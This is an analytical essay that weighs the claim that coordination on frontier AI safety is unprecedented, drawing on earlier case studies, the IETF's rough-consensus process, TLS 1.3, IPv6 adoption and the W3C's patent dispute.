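# Is AI safety coordination unprecedented? A comparison with past cross-company technical standards efforts

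## The claim that AI coordination has no precedent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. In late 2026 those companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They compete for customers, staff and investors. Their leaders also warn that the products could do serious harm, and that a company that holds back alone will lose ground. The usual name for the solution is "coordination", which means adopting common safety tests and limits, and perhaps agreeing to slow down. The subject became pressing in September 2026, when the heads of four laboratories endorsed a slower pace and six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes.

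People in the field often add that nobody has done anything like this before. If they are wrong, even in part, anyone planning such an agreement has decades of records to learn from. Engineers from competing firms have long written the internet's rules together in the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium. Biologists who had halted certain genetic experiments met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming them. Carmakers build to common crash tests, and they once agreed among themselves to hold a technology back.

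### Two kinds of standard

A technical standard is a written specification or test that many organisations agree to follow. Standards bodies write and maintain these standards, and one of them, the International Organization for Standardization, has almost 25,000 in force. Whether a standard is a precedent for AI safety coordination depends a good deal on its purpose.

An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. Someone who buys a phone with a USB-C socket can charge it with a cable from almost any maker. A small phone company that invented its own plug would only make its phone harder to sell, so it has a reason to follow the standard. Makers may fight over whose design should become the standard, but once they have settled that, few of them gain by departing from it.

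A safety standard protects users or third parties, so companies can have an incentive to ignore it. A child-resistant cap on a pill bottle protects toddlers, who don't buy the pills, while it costs the maker money and annoys adult buyers. A maker who left it off would save a little on each bottle. Safety standards therefore tend to need a way to check compliance, and often a law, or a credible threat of one, that applies if voluntary rules fail. The distinction between safety and interoperability standards isn't absolute, since some buyers will pay extra for a safe car. Still, a precedent from interoperability standards shows only that rivals can write rules together, not that they would obey rules that cost them money.

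### Four versions of the claim

The word "unprecedented" gets attached to at least four different statements:

1. AI is a technology unlike any other.
2. Rival companies have never cooperated on safety.
3. Rivals have never agreed to slow down.
4. Nobody has set standards for something its own makers understand so little.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came close to saying that AI is unlike any other technology when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that it would probably bring challenges "that we have no prior experience in handling". In the same month Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprints, that AI able to build itself "would be a major development in the history of technology". That does not make AI unprecedented, since the steam engine was a major development too. Amodei's essay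 also groups AI with nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution as one of the "rare technologies" that change every area of policy, which implies that AI has at least a few predecessors.

Journalists have described cooperation between AI companies on safety as rare, which is a weaker claim than that it has no precedent. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the four laboratories that endorsed a slower pace as companies that "rarely agree on anything". Huamani and Chan (2026) also used the word "rare" in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, written for the Associated Press. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) uses it too, in reporting that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect Chinese competitors who extract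 results from American models in breach of the terms of service. This cooperation protects a common commercial interest against outsiders, so it is little evidence of whether the members would accept safety rules that bind themselves, but it does show that they can work together.

The claim about slowing down has better support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The group's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) says the industry did not heed the letter. In July 2026 senior people at the frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement on the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports the signatories' view that every company and every country faces pressure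 not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. Anthropic had already said in June, in a statement quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as adding that a meaningful pause would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

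These remarks all concern today's AI companies and leave open whether rivals in another industry ever agreed to hold back. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to arms-control agreements as a precedent. But governments make those agreements, so they are poor evidence of what competing firms will do.

The claim about developers' ignorance has the most exact source, Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which called the field's failure to understand its own creations "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Amodei argues that an ordinary program does something because a programmer wrote that behaviour into it. The developers of a generative model choose its general architecture, data and training method, but the mechanisms that produce its answers emerge during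 training. Inspecting the model reveals only billions of numbers. He compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape.

A footnote to Amodei's essay lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain. None of these is an engineered product, so the list does not contradict him. But governments regulate banks without a detailed understanding of economies, and they approve drugs based on evidence of their effects on patients, sometimes long before anyone can explain how the drugs work. When experts on a standards committee cannot agree on any way to verify that a product is safe enough, the committee can publish a standard that gives the product no way to comply. Where the law requires compliance, the product then stays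 off the market. A lack of understanding makes a safety standard harder to write and harder to comply with. Amodei's sentence does not include the further claim that nobody can set a standard for something we do not understand, although he did think in 2025 that a law requiring companies to inspect the inner workings of their models would be premature, because it was unclear what such a law should require.

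Two of the four statements describe a technology, and the other two describe how competitors behave. Evidence for one kind of statement does little to support the other, since an old kind of agreement may suit an entirely new technology, and companies that make a familiar product may never agree on anything.

### The case for continuity

In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputed the claim that AI is unique. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* names nobody who makes the claim ("We hear it all the time") and places AI in a line of general-purpose technologies that includes electricity, motorised transport and telecommunications, all of which caused serious problems that societies managed. The ideas behind AI are also old. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, machine learning from the 1950s,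 and the turn to statistical methods from the 1990s. ITIF attributes the recent leap more to internet data, processing power and cheap storage than to any fundamental breakthrough, and argues that ordinary rules, revised as the technology develops, will be enough.

A technology's long history doesn't limit its effects, though. Decades of published physics also preceded the atomic bomb. Some of ITIF's supporting remarks are already dated. The essay lists software among the fields that still need human oversight, but by June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems. Software may still need human oversight, but of a much more limited kind. More importantly, ITIF assumes in its conclusion that somebody will make the evolving rules, while the dispute is over whether competitors can do so.

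Amodei's June 2026 essay makes a case for continuity as well as a claim of novelty. He writes that the best analogy "at least at the current stage" is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposes following the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Developers of AI models above a computing-power threshold would have to submit them to a qualified third party, which would test for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release. He allows that the most powerful systems may come to look more like weaponizable nuclear material, in which case he would want harsher measures. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, also drew a comparison with aviation,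 telling Huamani and Chan that the industry might measure success as airlines do, by years without a crash.

In aviation, cars and drugs, a government writes the rules or backs them. These industries are therefore precedents for regulating a dangerous product, and only incidentally for rivals restraining themselves.

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. He cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff. Within days, the political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Both accept that another industry has embedded inspectors, but they disagree about whether inspectors are worth much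 without penalties. That disagreement is far more useful than one over the word "unprecedented". By November, Amodei (2026) was offering principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Earlier attempts to compare

Several people have already gone through the historical record with AI in mind. In 2021 Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for occasions on which private actors had coordinated on problems not obviously related to profit, with little help from governments or standards bodies. Loke, then a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gathered 20 leads from internet searches, the academic literature and colleagues, spent an hour or two on each, and scored it 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort (P), whether the danger fell on third parties (N), and whether the matter involved technology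 (T). The first and last counted double, so the composite score was

(2P + N + 2T) / 5.

Under these weights, a privately led effort on a technology that endangered no outsiders scores (10 + 1 + 10) / 5 = 4.2, while a government-led effort on one that gravely endangered them scores (2 + 5 + 10) / 5 = 3.4. Loke was looking for private initiative first and danger second, which is reasonable for a study of self-governance but leaves out most of the history of safety regulation.

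Seven leads looked somewhat like AI development, and Loke dropped one of them for lack of information. The remaining six were:

- the physicists around Leo Szilard, who tried in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany
- the Asilomar conference
- biology journals that tried to restrict the publication of research with possible weapons uses
- the synthetic biology community
- the makers of synthetic DNA
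- nanotechnology

Loke judged Szilard's campaign and Asilomar the most successful. Loke thinks such self-governance is rare mostly because powerful technologies with both peaceful and military uses are rare, and governments developed many of them.

Loke used the six cases to identify five factors that seem to make such efforts more likely. The danger has to be salient, as it was to physicists with a war under way. It helps if a government looks ready to step in, although that threat was missing in Szilard's case. A small field makes agreement easier. Support from gatekeepers, such as scientific journals or large customers, can also help, as can support from eminent scientists. Enrico Fermi's reluctant decision to withhold a result was a turning point for Szilard.

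The makers of synthetic DNA deserve more attention than Loke's ranking gives them, because they are the clearest of the six examples involving competing companies. Four firms held 80 percent of the market. Large pharmaceutical customers pressed them to screen orders and buyers so that nobody could order the makings of a weapon, and the manufacturers agreed on screening standards. The US health department later issued its own document, which Loke found weaker than either of the private standards. So rival companies in a concentrated industry have cooperated on safety at least once to protect outsiders, though screening customers is presumably a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product.

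In the RAND Corporation report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance, and also because they differ widely. He rated each on features that affect how it can be controlled.

| Technology | Dangerous? | Military as well as civilian uses? | Hard for newcomers to enter? | Physical things to control? |
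|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so as time went on | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The internet is marked "no" on risk because nobody foresaw much danger to life when it began. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. Like nuclear technology, it is an expensive field to enter, but its end products are files, which can be leaked and copied as encryption software was.

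Vermeer draws conditional advice from this. If AI proves very dangerous, costly to build and dependent on physical things that inspectors can track, nuclear governance is the nearest model. If it poses minimal risk, private and consensual arrangements like the internet's will be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap to build, the practices of genetic engineers are the better guide. The American attempt to restrict encryption is a warning in that case, since determined users obtained strong encryption anyway and American firms lost sales. Vermeer was sceptical about a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt) as long as researchers lack a consensus on the dangers. He noted that many of the people who wrote and signed the 2023 pause letter ignored it.

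The largest collection of case studies began in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, offered to pay for studies of standards that companies follow for the sake of social welfare. About forty are now available. They cover biosafety rules, international bank regulation, payment-card security, fair trade, doping controls in boxing and the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, among other subjects. Karnofsky saw plenty of precedent for companies voluntarily adopting standards written by third parties, and for governments later turning such standards into law. He asked particularly for high-stakes cases, audits that require more judgement than a checklist, and failures such as the credit ratings that misjudged risky bonds. Each author used a different method, and the collection can't be used to calculate a success rate.

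### What a handful of cases can settle

One good counterexample refutes a claim that something has never happened, however it was found. Small samples are poor evidence for almost anything else. Loke's 20 leads came from searches and acquaintances, so they favour famous episodes, and Loke admits that a search for distinct efforts probably missed industries where self-governance developed gradually. Vermeer's four cases are ones that advocates had already made popular. Neither set can show how often rivals who try to agree succeed, because failed attempts leave few records.

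It is even harder to tell what made the efforts succeed. Loke compares six cases, several of them from biotechnology, on five factors, and the most successful efforts had nearly all the factors at once. As Loke acknowledges, any one factor might have been responsible, or something not on the list, such as the war in Szilard's case. It may matter more that Loke dropped two other planned features, conflicting interests and uncertainty about the risks, because an hour of reading per case was too little to judge them. People who call AI coordination unprecedented would most want evidence on those two features.

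Another objection is that no past case counts because AI is different in kind. The pseudonymous writer AgentMa (2026) calls this premise self-sealing in *But AI is Different*. AgentMa was writing about arguments for catastrophic risk, in which people answer a historical base rate by saying that a sufficiently powerful future system would escape it. Because that system has no fixed description, it can differ in whatever way the argument needs. The same reasoning can be used to dismiss precedents for coordination. A commenter replied that history is a good guide to how fast a technology spreads through the economy but a poor guide to whether AI can do all human intellectual work, because no earlier technology had so clear a mechanism for doing it. These points can both be right. A difference between AI and an older case counts against the comparison when someone can name the step in the older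 arrangement that the difference would break. For example, if carmakers took ten years to reach an agreement, the speed of AI development would be such a difference.

So each case has to give up its working parts. The same six questions apply to all of them:

1. Who took part, and what did each party stand to gain or lose? Firms that profit from a common rule are weak evidence about firms that pay for one.
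2. What exactly did they agree to do, or to stop doing?
3. How could anyone find out whether a party complied?
4. What happened to a party that did not, and who had the power to make it happen?
5. How long did it take, from the first proposal to general practice?
6. Did it work? Parties can follow an agreement faithfully while the danger stays where it was, so compliance and safety need separate answers.

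## The Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let separately owned networks work as one internet. These standards cover how computers address data to one another, how mail passes between servers and how browsers encrypt their connections to websites. Engineers from competing companies have written them together for forty years, without a contract between the companies or the power to enforce the standards.

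The IETF began in January 1986, when 21 researchers, all funded by the US government, met in San Diego to work on the machines that connected research networks. Equipment makers began attending later that year. The internet's engineers were already circulating numbered technical notes called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) traces to 1969 and the ARPANET, the US military's research network. The IETF still publishes its work as RFCs, including its own rules.

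The IETF's way of making decisions took shape during a dispute in 1992. Engineers could see by then that the internet would run out of addresses, and the Internet Architecture Board, a small senior committee, proposed to base the replacement for the Internet Protocol on a protocol from the International Organization for Standardization. Many IETF participants were furious that a committee had made the choice without them. At the IETF's July meeting, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that the group rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". The board backed down, and the power to approve standards later passed to a different committee.

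### Who takes part

Anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that the organisation does not vote partly because it has participants but no members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Groups meet in person three times a year, but participants are supposed to make final decisions on the public mailing lists.

People also take part as individuals. *Antitrust Guidelines for IETF Participants* (Halpern and Daley, 2024) restates the IETF's expectation that engineers will look for the best solution for the whole internet, regardless of what suits their own vendor or network. Their individual status is partly a formality. An RFC normally prints its author's employer beside the name, employers usually pay for the time and travel, and Halpern and Daley warn that outsiders may attribute an engineer's actions there to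 the employer. Still, the arrangement has a practical effect, since a company cannot sign or refuse to sign an IETF standard and can only send people to argue about it.

### From draft to RFC

Bradner's 1996 rules, with later amendments, set out how a proposal becomes a standard.

1. Somebody writes an Internet-Draft and posts it in a public directory. A draft has no official standing, and it lapses after six months unless the author revises it.
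2. A working group, which the IETF's leadership sets up to deal with one topic, takes the draft on and argues about it, usually through many revisions.
3. When the chair of the working group judges that it has reached rough consensus, the group recommends the draft to its area director, who manages a set of related groups.
4. The area directors and the chair of the IETF together form the Internet Engineering Steering Group. They check the draft's quality and announce a "Last-Call" to the whole IETF, which lasts at least two weeks for a working group's draft and four for an individual's. Anyone may comment.
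5. If the steering group approves, the editor publishes the text as an RFC with the status of Proposed Standard.
6. After at least six months and some experience of use, the steering group can promote it to Internet Standard.

Someone who thinks a group has ignored an argument or made a technical mistake can appeal to the chair, then the area director, then the steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board. All of this is public, including the mailing list archives.

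### Rough consensus

Resnick argues that rough consensus depends on whether a group has answered the objections to a proposal, not on what percentage supports it. The IETF's own working-group rules of the 1990s made it easy to mistake rough consensus for a large majority, because they used the phrase "dominant view" and included a remark that 51 percent was too few. Suppose a hundred people support a protocol and five object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the five, the group has no consensus. Now suppose that six experts settle on a well-understood algorithm over the objection of one of them, who prefers his own. He then gets a hundred colleagues from his company to write in on his side, but none of them gives a reason when the chair asks. Resnick says the chair may declare consensus despite the hundred messages, because the group has already answered the objection.

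The chair therefore keeps track of open objections. Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, because asking whether everyone is happy with A invites complaints from people who merely prefer B. In a meeting, the chair may ask each side to hum, which gives a sense of the room without producing a number that someone could mistake for a result. Discussion should follow the hum. Resnick strongly criticizes horse-trading, in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, leaving the group with two unsolved problems.

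A 2013 review of Resnick's draft complained that it changed IETF practice while claiming to explain it, and Resnick himself concedes that chairs often just count how many people are on each side. Whether the draft describes existing practice or changes it, a company gains little by filling a meeting with its supporters, which it could easily do because anyone may join the IETF. But this makes the process depend heavily on the chair, who has to understand the technology well enough to tell an objection that has been answered from one that is merely unpopular.

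### Two implementations

Standards committees can easily agree on specifications that nobody has to build. Engineers call the result a paper standard, meaning a specification with official approval but few or no working products. The IETF guarded against this with a rule that Bradner's document describes in detail. Before a specification could advance from Proposed Standard, at least two teams had to build it from different code bases, and their programs had to work with each other. The rule applied to every option and feature. If two teams had not shown that a feature worked, the group had to remove the feature or leave the specification at Proposed Standard.

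The rule works because written specifications contain ambiguities that their writers miss. For example, a specification might require a program to send "the length of the message" without saying whether the length includes the header. If one team counts the header and the other doesn't, the mistake shows up the first time the two programs exchange messages. The code bases must be separate because teams that started from the same code would share the same misreading. The rule also discourages compromises that include every company's favourite option, since somebody has to build each option twice.

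In 2011 Housley, Crocker and Burger, in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, merged the upper two of Bradner's three ranks. An Internet Standard now needs:

- at least two independent implementations that work together, in wide and successful use
- no known errors in the text that would stop a new product from working with existing ones
- no unused features that make the specification much harder to build
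- where the technology needs a patent licence, at least two separate and successful uses of the licensing process

Housley and colleagues' reason for the reform weakens the case that the two-implementation rule worked as a filter. The vast majority of standards-track documents were published as Proposed Standards and never advanced, so they never had to meet the rule. The steering group had also never carried out the yearly reviews that the 1996 rules required. Housley and colleagues found no ill effects from this, and they dropped the requirement along with the formal report on interoperability. Bradner had advised against deploying a Proposed Standard anywhere that a disruption would matter. Salz and Bradner's (2026) draft of a new rulebook, also called *The Internet Standards Process*, drops that advice and describes Proposed Standards as fit to deploy, but still requires two implementations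 at the top rank.

In practice, most filtering happens earlier and informally. Engineers bring working programs to meetings and test them against each other while the text is still changing, and a proposal that nobody has built struggles to win support on the mailing list.

The IETF has no inspectors to check compliance. If a product departs from the standard, it fails to connect, its customers complain, and the maker fixes it. But this only catches faults that disrupt a product's connection with others. OpenSSL, an encryption library used by a large share of web servers, worked well with other software for two years while a bug called Heartbleed let strangers read pieces of a server's memory. Two programs can interoperate and both be unsafe, which limits what a two-implementations rule could do for tests of AI models.

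### Patents and competition law

If a participant steers a group towards a technology that his employer has secretly patented, every other company could have to pay to use it. To prevent this, *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) requires each individual who contributes to a discussion to disclose patents and patent applications that may cover the technology. The rule applies to those that belong to the participant or the employer and that the participant reasonably and personally knows of. Participants don't have to search a patent portfolio, but a company cannot deliberately keep its engineer ignorant to escape the rule. Someone whose employer forbids disclosure must stay out of the discussion. A blanket statement that patents may exist doesn't satisfy the rule unless it promises free licences.

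The IETF takes no position on whether patents are valid and does not require their owners to license them. Working groups weigh the disclosures for themselves and generally prefer technology that is free to use. They are stricter about security features that every product must include. These should have no known patent claims, or a free licence, unless the group records a very good reason for an exception. The IETF can sanction a participant who hides a patent, and a court may refuse to enforce the patent. The patent rules are the most legalistic part of the process, and they cover the point where a participant has most to gain by cheating.

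Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, so the IETF, which is full of competitors, has to take care. Halpern and Daley rely mainly on its ordinary practices of open participation, decisions on technical grounds and a right of appeal. They also list subjects to avoid, including prices, profit margins, particular companies' suppliers and market opportunities, and employee pay, and warn that any agreement to restrain competition carries a risk. Rivals can therefore safely use the IETF to agree on how a product should work, but it is a poor place to agree on whether or when to sell it.

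### TLS 1.3

Most IETF standards are interoperability standards. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, is a partial exception because it also protects the user. Some powerful organisations would have preferred it weaker, and TLS 1.3 shows how the IETF handles such a conflict.

Work began in earnest in 2014, after a run of published attacks on older versions. The working group posted its first draft that April and draft 28 in March 2018, and the RFC was published that August. Its editor was Eric Rescorla of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Long before the text was final, companies were building the protocol and academic cryptographers were checking the drafts for flaws with automated proof tools. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues found that a planned method for users to prove their identity late in a connection would have let an attacker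 impersonate them, and the group changed the design.

The objection came from operators who wanted to read traffic on their own networks. Older versions of TLS let a browser choose a secret, encrypt it with the server's long-lived public key and send it to the server. Anyone with a copy of the server's private key could then decrypt the whole conversation, even from a recording made months before. Banks and other large companies put copies of the key in monitoring equipment inside their data centres to check for fraud, malware and faults without slowing anything down. But thieves and spies could also read the traffic if they stole that one key, and the working group had decided early to remove this method. In TLS 1.3 each full connection makes fresh keys that both sides throw away afterwards, so a stolen long-term key can't be used to decrypt past traffic. Cryptographers call this forward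 secrecy.

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy, who worked for a group representing large American financial companies, wrote to the mailing list to ask the working group to keep the old method. He pointed out that his industry was legally required to monitor its systems and would struggle to do so without it. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson answered with a flat no, because the working group was trying to make the internet more secure. He added that the banks had come rather late. Anyone could have joined the list in 2014, but one weakness of an open process is that people who don't follow it learn of its decisions only when the work is nearly finished.

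In 2017 the operators' allies, including Matthew Green, Ralph Droms and Russ Housley, proposed that a data centre's servers could reuse one key and share it with the monitoring equipment. Critics replied that a browser could not reliably detect this and that nothing would confine the method to data centres. Housley and Droms then proposed a version in which the browser had to opt in. At the London meeting in March 2018 the chairs asked the room to hum on whether to take up this work and found no consensus to do so, and TLS 1.3 went ahead without it.

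The losing side went elsewhere, and later in 2018 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, a separate standards body, published a variant for company networks with a reusable key. It called the variant Enterprise TLS, but changed the name after the IETF objected to the use of "TLS". Companies could also keep older versions of TLS on internal networks or collect the keys on the servers themselves. The IETF decided what its own standard would contain but could not control what others wrote or ran. The objectors had a fair hearing and lost to people with a stronger technical argument, but it mattered at least as much that browser makers and the largest websites could deploy the protocol on the public internet without the banks' agreement.

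Faulty network equipment was another serious obstacle to TLS 1.3. Many companies and schools run devices that inspect passing connections, and some of these devices cut off any connection they did not recognise. When Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in its Chrome browser in early 2017, some school laptops lost their connections, and Google had to turn it off again. Tests by the browser makers showed that a small but unacceptable share of connections failed. Because nobody could make the owners of the faulty devices repair them, the working group made the opening messages of TLS 1.3 look like those of TLS 1.2 resuming an earlier session, which the devices let through.

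Adoption was very quick after that. Chrome and Firefox shipped the final version in October 2018, whereas browsers had taken about five years to turn on TLS 1.2 by default. Facebook reported in August 2018, the month of publication, that TLS 1.3 already protected more than half of its internet traffic, and by 2024 about 70 percent of some 150,000 popular websites in the SSL Pulse survey supported it. Each adopter benefited immediately because a new connection needs one fewer round trip before data can flow, so pages load faster. A browser that connects to an older server falls back to TLS 1.2. TLS 1.3 spread this widely as a Proposed Standard, without passing the formal two-implementations test.

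### What commercial interests cost

Four years is a long time for a document that most participants wanted. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe tried to measure how much of the delay in such committees comes from the money at stake. He used records of the IETF's committees and proposals from 1993 to 2003, when the internet changed from a research network into a business.

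He starts from a model of a committee with *k* + 1 members, each backing its own design. In every round the members pay something to take part and may improve their designs. The member whose design is best, with quality *x*, offers each of the others a concession that costs *b*, such as a cheap patent licence or a change to the text. The design becomes the standard only if everyone accepts. A member whose own design has lost accepts when

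π(*x*, 0) + γ*b* ≥ β*V*.

Here π(*x*, 0) is what the standard is worth to a loser, and *V* is the value of carrying on to another round, which β discounts because it comes later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the part of the concession's cost that reaches the person receiving it. The winner gets π(*x*, 1), which is larger, pays *b* to each of the *k* losers, and goes ahead when

π(*x*, 1) − *kb* ≥ β*V*.

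If concessions are as good as cash, γ equals 1. Adding the *k* losers' conditions to the winner's makes *b* cancel out:

*k*π(*x*, 0) + π(*x*, 1) ≥ (*k* + 1)β*V*.

The committee then settles as soon as the standard is worth more to its members as a group than another round of talks. Any delay until that point is useful because the designs are still getting better. If γ is one half, a winner must give up 20 to make a loser better off by 10. Some deals that would benefit the group as a whole fall through, and the committee keeps arguing after it has a good enough design. This excess delay also disappears if winning carries no private prize, because there are no losers to compensate.

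To test this, Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of a committee's participants who came from the private sector, which he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He also needed to estimate how long a document would have taken without conflict. The IETF publishes some RFCs as information or experiments, without endorsing them, and these go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same committee. Companies have much less reason to fight over these documents. So Simcoe compared how publication times changed for the two types of document as committees became more commercial, and attributed the difference to conflict over the standard.

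In the 2010 manuscript of the article, Simcoe estimates that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed to make a standard. The private-sector share grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which at that rate would add 234 days, or almost eight months. The effect increased over time and was larger for the protocols closest to applications, where the technology changed fastest. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because these authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

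The comparison is clever but has gaps. Commercial participants may have concentrated on the topics that were hardest for reasons other than rivalry, and an author who expects a fight can avoid it by publishing an experimental document, which would probably make the estimate too low. The figures also describe the internet of more than twenty years ago. But they are about the best available measurement of how rivalry affects a consensus process, and in this case it slowed agreement by months without preventing it. An eight-month delay mattered little for a protocol that would last twenty years, but in frontier AI it can be longer than the time between one model and its successor.

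### IPv6

Simcoe treats interoperability standards as self-enforcing once an industry settles on one. IPv6, the replacement for the internet's addressing system, shows how much self-enforcement depends on the industry settling on a standard first.

Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs an address. The older system, IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, which limits it to about 4.3 billion of them. After the dispute of 1992, the IETF designed IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses will not run out, and published the specification in December 1995. The global pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses was exhausted in February 2011. In June 2012, when large websites and network operators switched on IPv6 together for "World IPv6 Launch", fewer than 1 percent of Google's users connected over it. By late 2025, thirty years after the specification was published, Google's figure was between 45 and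 50 percent, while the Asia-Pacific address registry estimated the worldwide share at closer to 40 percent.

The quality of the IPv6 specification is not in dispute. It became a full Internet Standard in 2017 with many independent implementations, a requirement that TLS 1.3 never had to meet. But IPv6 is not directly compatible with IPv4, so a company that adopts it must also keep IPv4 running, or pay for translation, for as long as any customer or supplier relies on IPv4. The company bears this cost immediately but gets most of the benefit after others have adopted IPv6 too. Meanwhile, a workaround lets many devices share one IPv4 address, which complicates the network for everyone but is cheap for the company that installs it. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many of the world's programmers keep their code, was still unreachable over IPv6 in 2025.

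IPv6 adoption came first where companies had their own reasons to switch. Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator that launched in 2016 and signed up hundreds of millions of customers, could not have found IPv4 addresses for them all, and India is now among the leading countries in IPv6 adoption, along with France and Germany. In 2024 Amazon's cloud business began charging customers about $44 a year for each public IPv4 address, which gives them a small incentive to switch.

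Orders to adopt IPv6 have had mixed results. The US government told its agencies to move to IPv6 in 2005, again in 2010, and again in 2020, this time with a target of 80 percent of networked equipment running on IPv6 alone by late 2025. Apple had more success with its requirement, in force since June 2016, that iPhone apps work on IPv6-only networks. App developers had shown little interest in IPv6 until then, but they complied because they had no other way to get their apps onto the phone.

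## The World Wide Web Consortium

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for how browsers handle web pages. They include CSS, which controls how pages look, and for most of the organisation's history they included HTML, the language pages are written in. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the W3C in October 1994. Its members are organisations, unlike the IETF's participants. W3C's *Who we are* lists 335 members in January 2026, and their dues pay for most of a staff of about fifty. According to W3C's *Membership Fees*, a small company in India pays $1,905 a year and a large one in France pays €59,500.

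Members send people to the groups that matter to their business. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) used the number of representatives each member assigned to a group as a proxy for the member's interests, and found five areas of focus. One combines advertising with privacy, so companies whose business depends on collecting data help write the rules for data collection.

### Stages and objections

The W3C calls a finished standard a Recommendation. A working group, ideally of fewer than 15 people, publishes a first draft and revises it in public. After outsiders have had a fair chance to comment, the draft becomes a Candidate Recommendation, and the group gathers evidence that it works in real software. This requirement is a looser version of the IETF's two-implementations rule. Each member organisation may then submit one review. In August 2025 the W3C removed another stage before Recommendation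 to save administrative steps (W3C, 2025).

The W3C (2023) process rules define consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection from anyone. A chair may still record a decision over dissent once the group has properly considered the dissenters' concerns, so the rule is closer to the IETF's rough consensus than its definition suggests. Groups vote only as a last resort, and each organisation gets one vote however many people it has in the group.

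Anyone, member or not, can challenge a decision by filing a Formal Objection. The staff have up to 90 days to find a compromise. If they fail, the case goes to a council drawn from two mostly elected committees, which upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons. Member organisations can appeal against the council's decision, and if 5 percent of them support the appeal within a week, all members vote. Before the council existed, Berners-Lee decided objections as the W3C's Director.

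### The patent dispute

In 1999 a patent claim interrupted work on P3P, a format in which websites could describe their privacy practices to browsers. A legal analysis removed the threat, but the claim led the W3C to start a working group on patents that October (InternetNews, *W3C Publishes Patent Policy Draft*, 2003). Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Nokia and Oracle took part.

The group's draft of August 2001 would have let the W3C build some standards on patented technology whose owners charged "reasonable and non-discriminatory" fees, as the owners of mobile-phone patents do. The draft drew thousands of emails. The largest group of complaints in W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001) concerned open-source developers, who give their programs away and let others copy them, so they have no income from which to pay a fee on each copy and no way to count the copies. Other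 writers predicted that the web would split into free and paid parts. A few defended the fees, arguing that companies have to recover their research spending.

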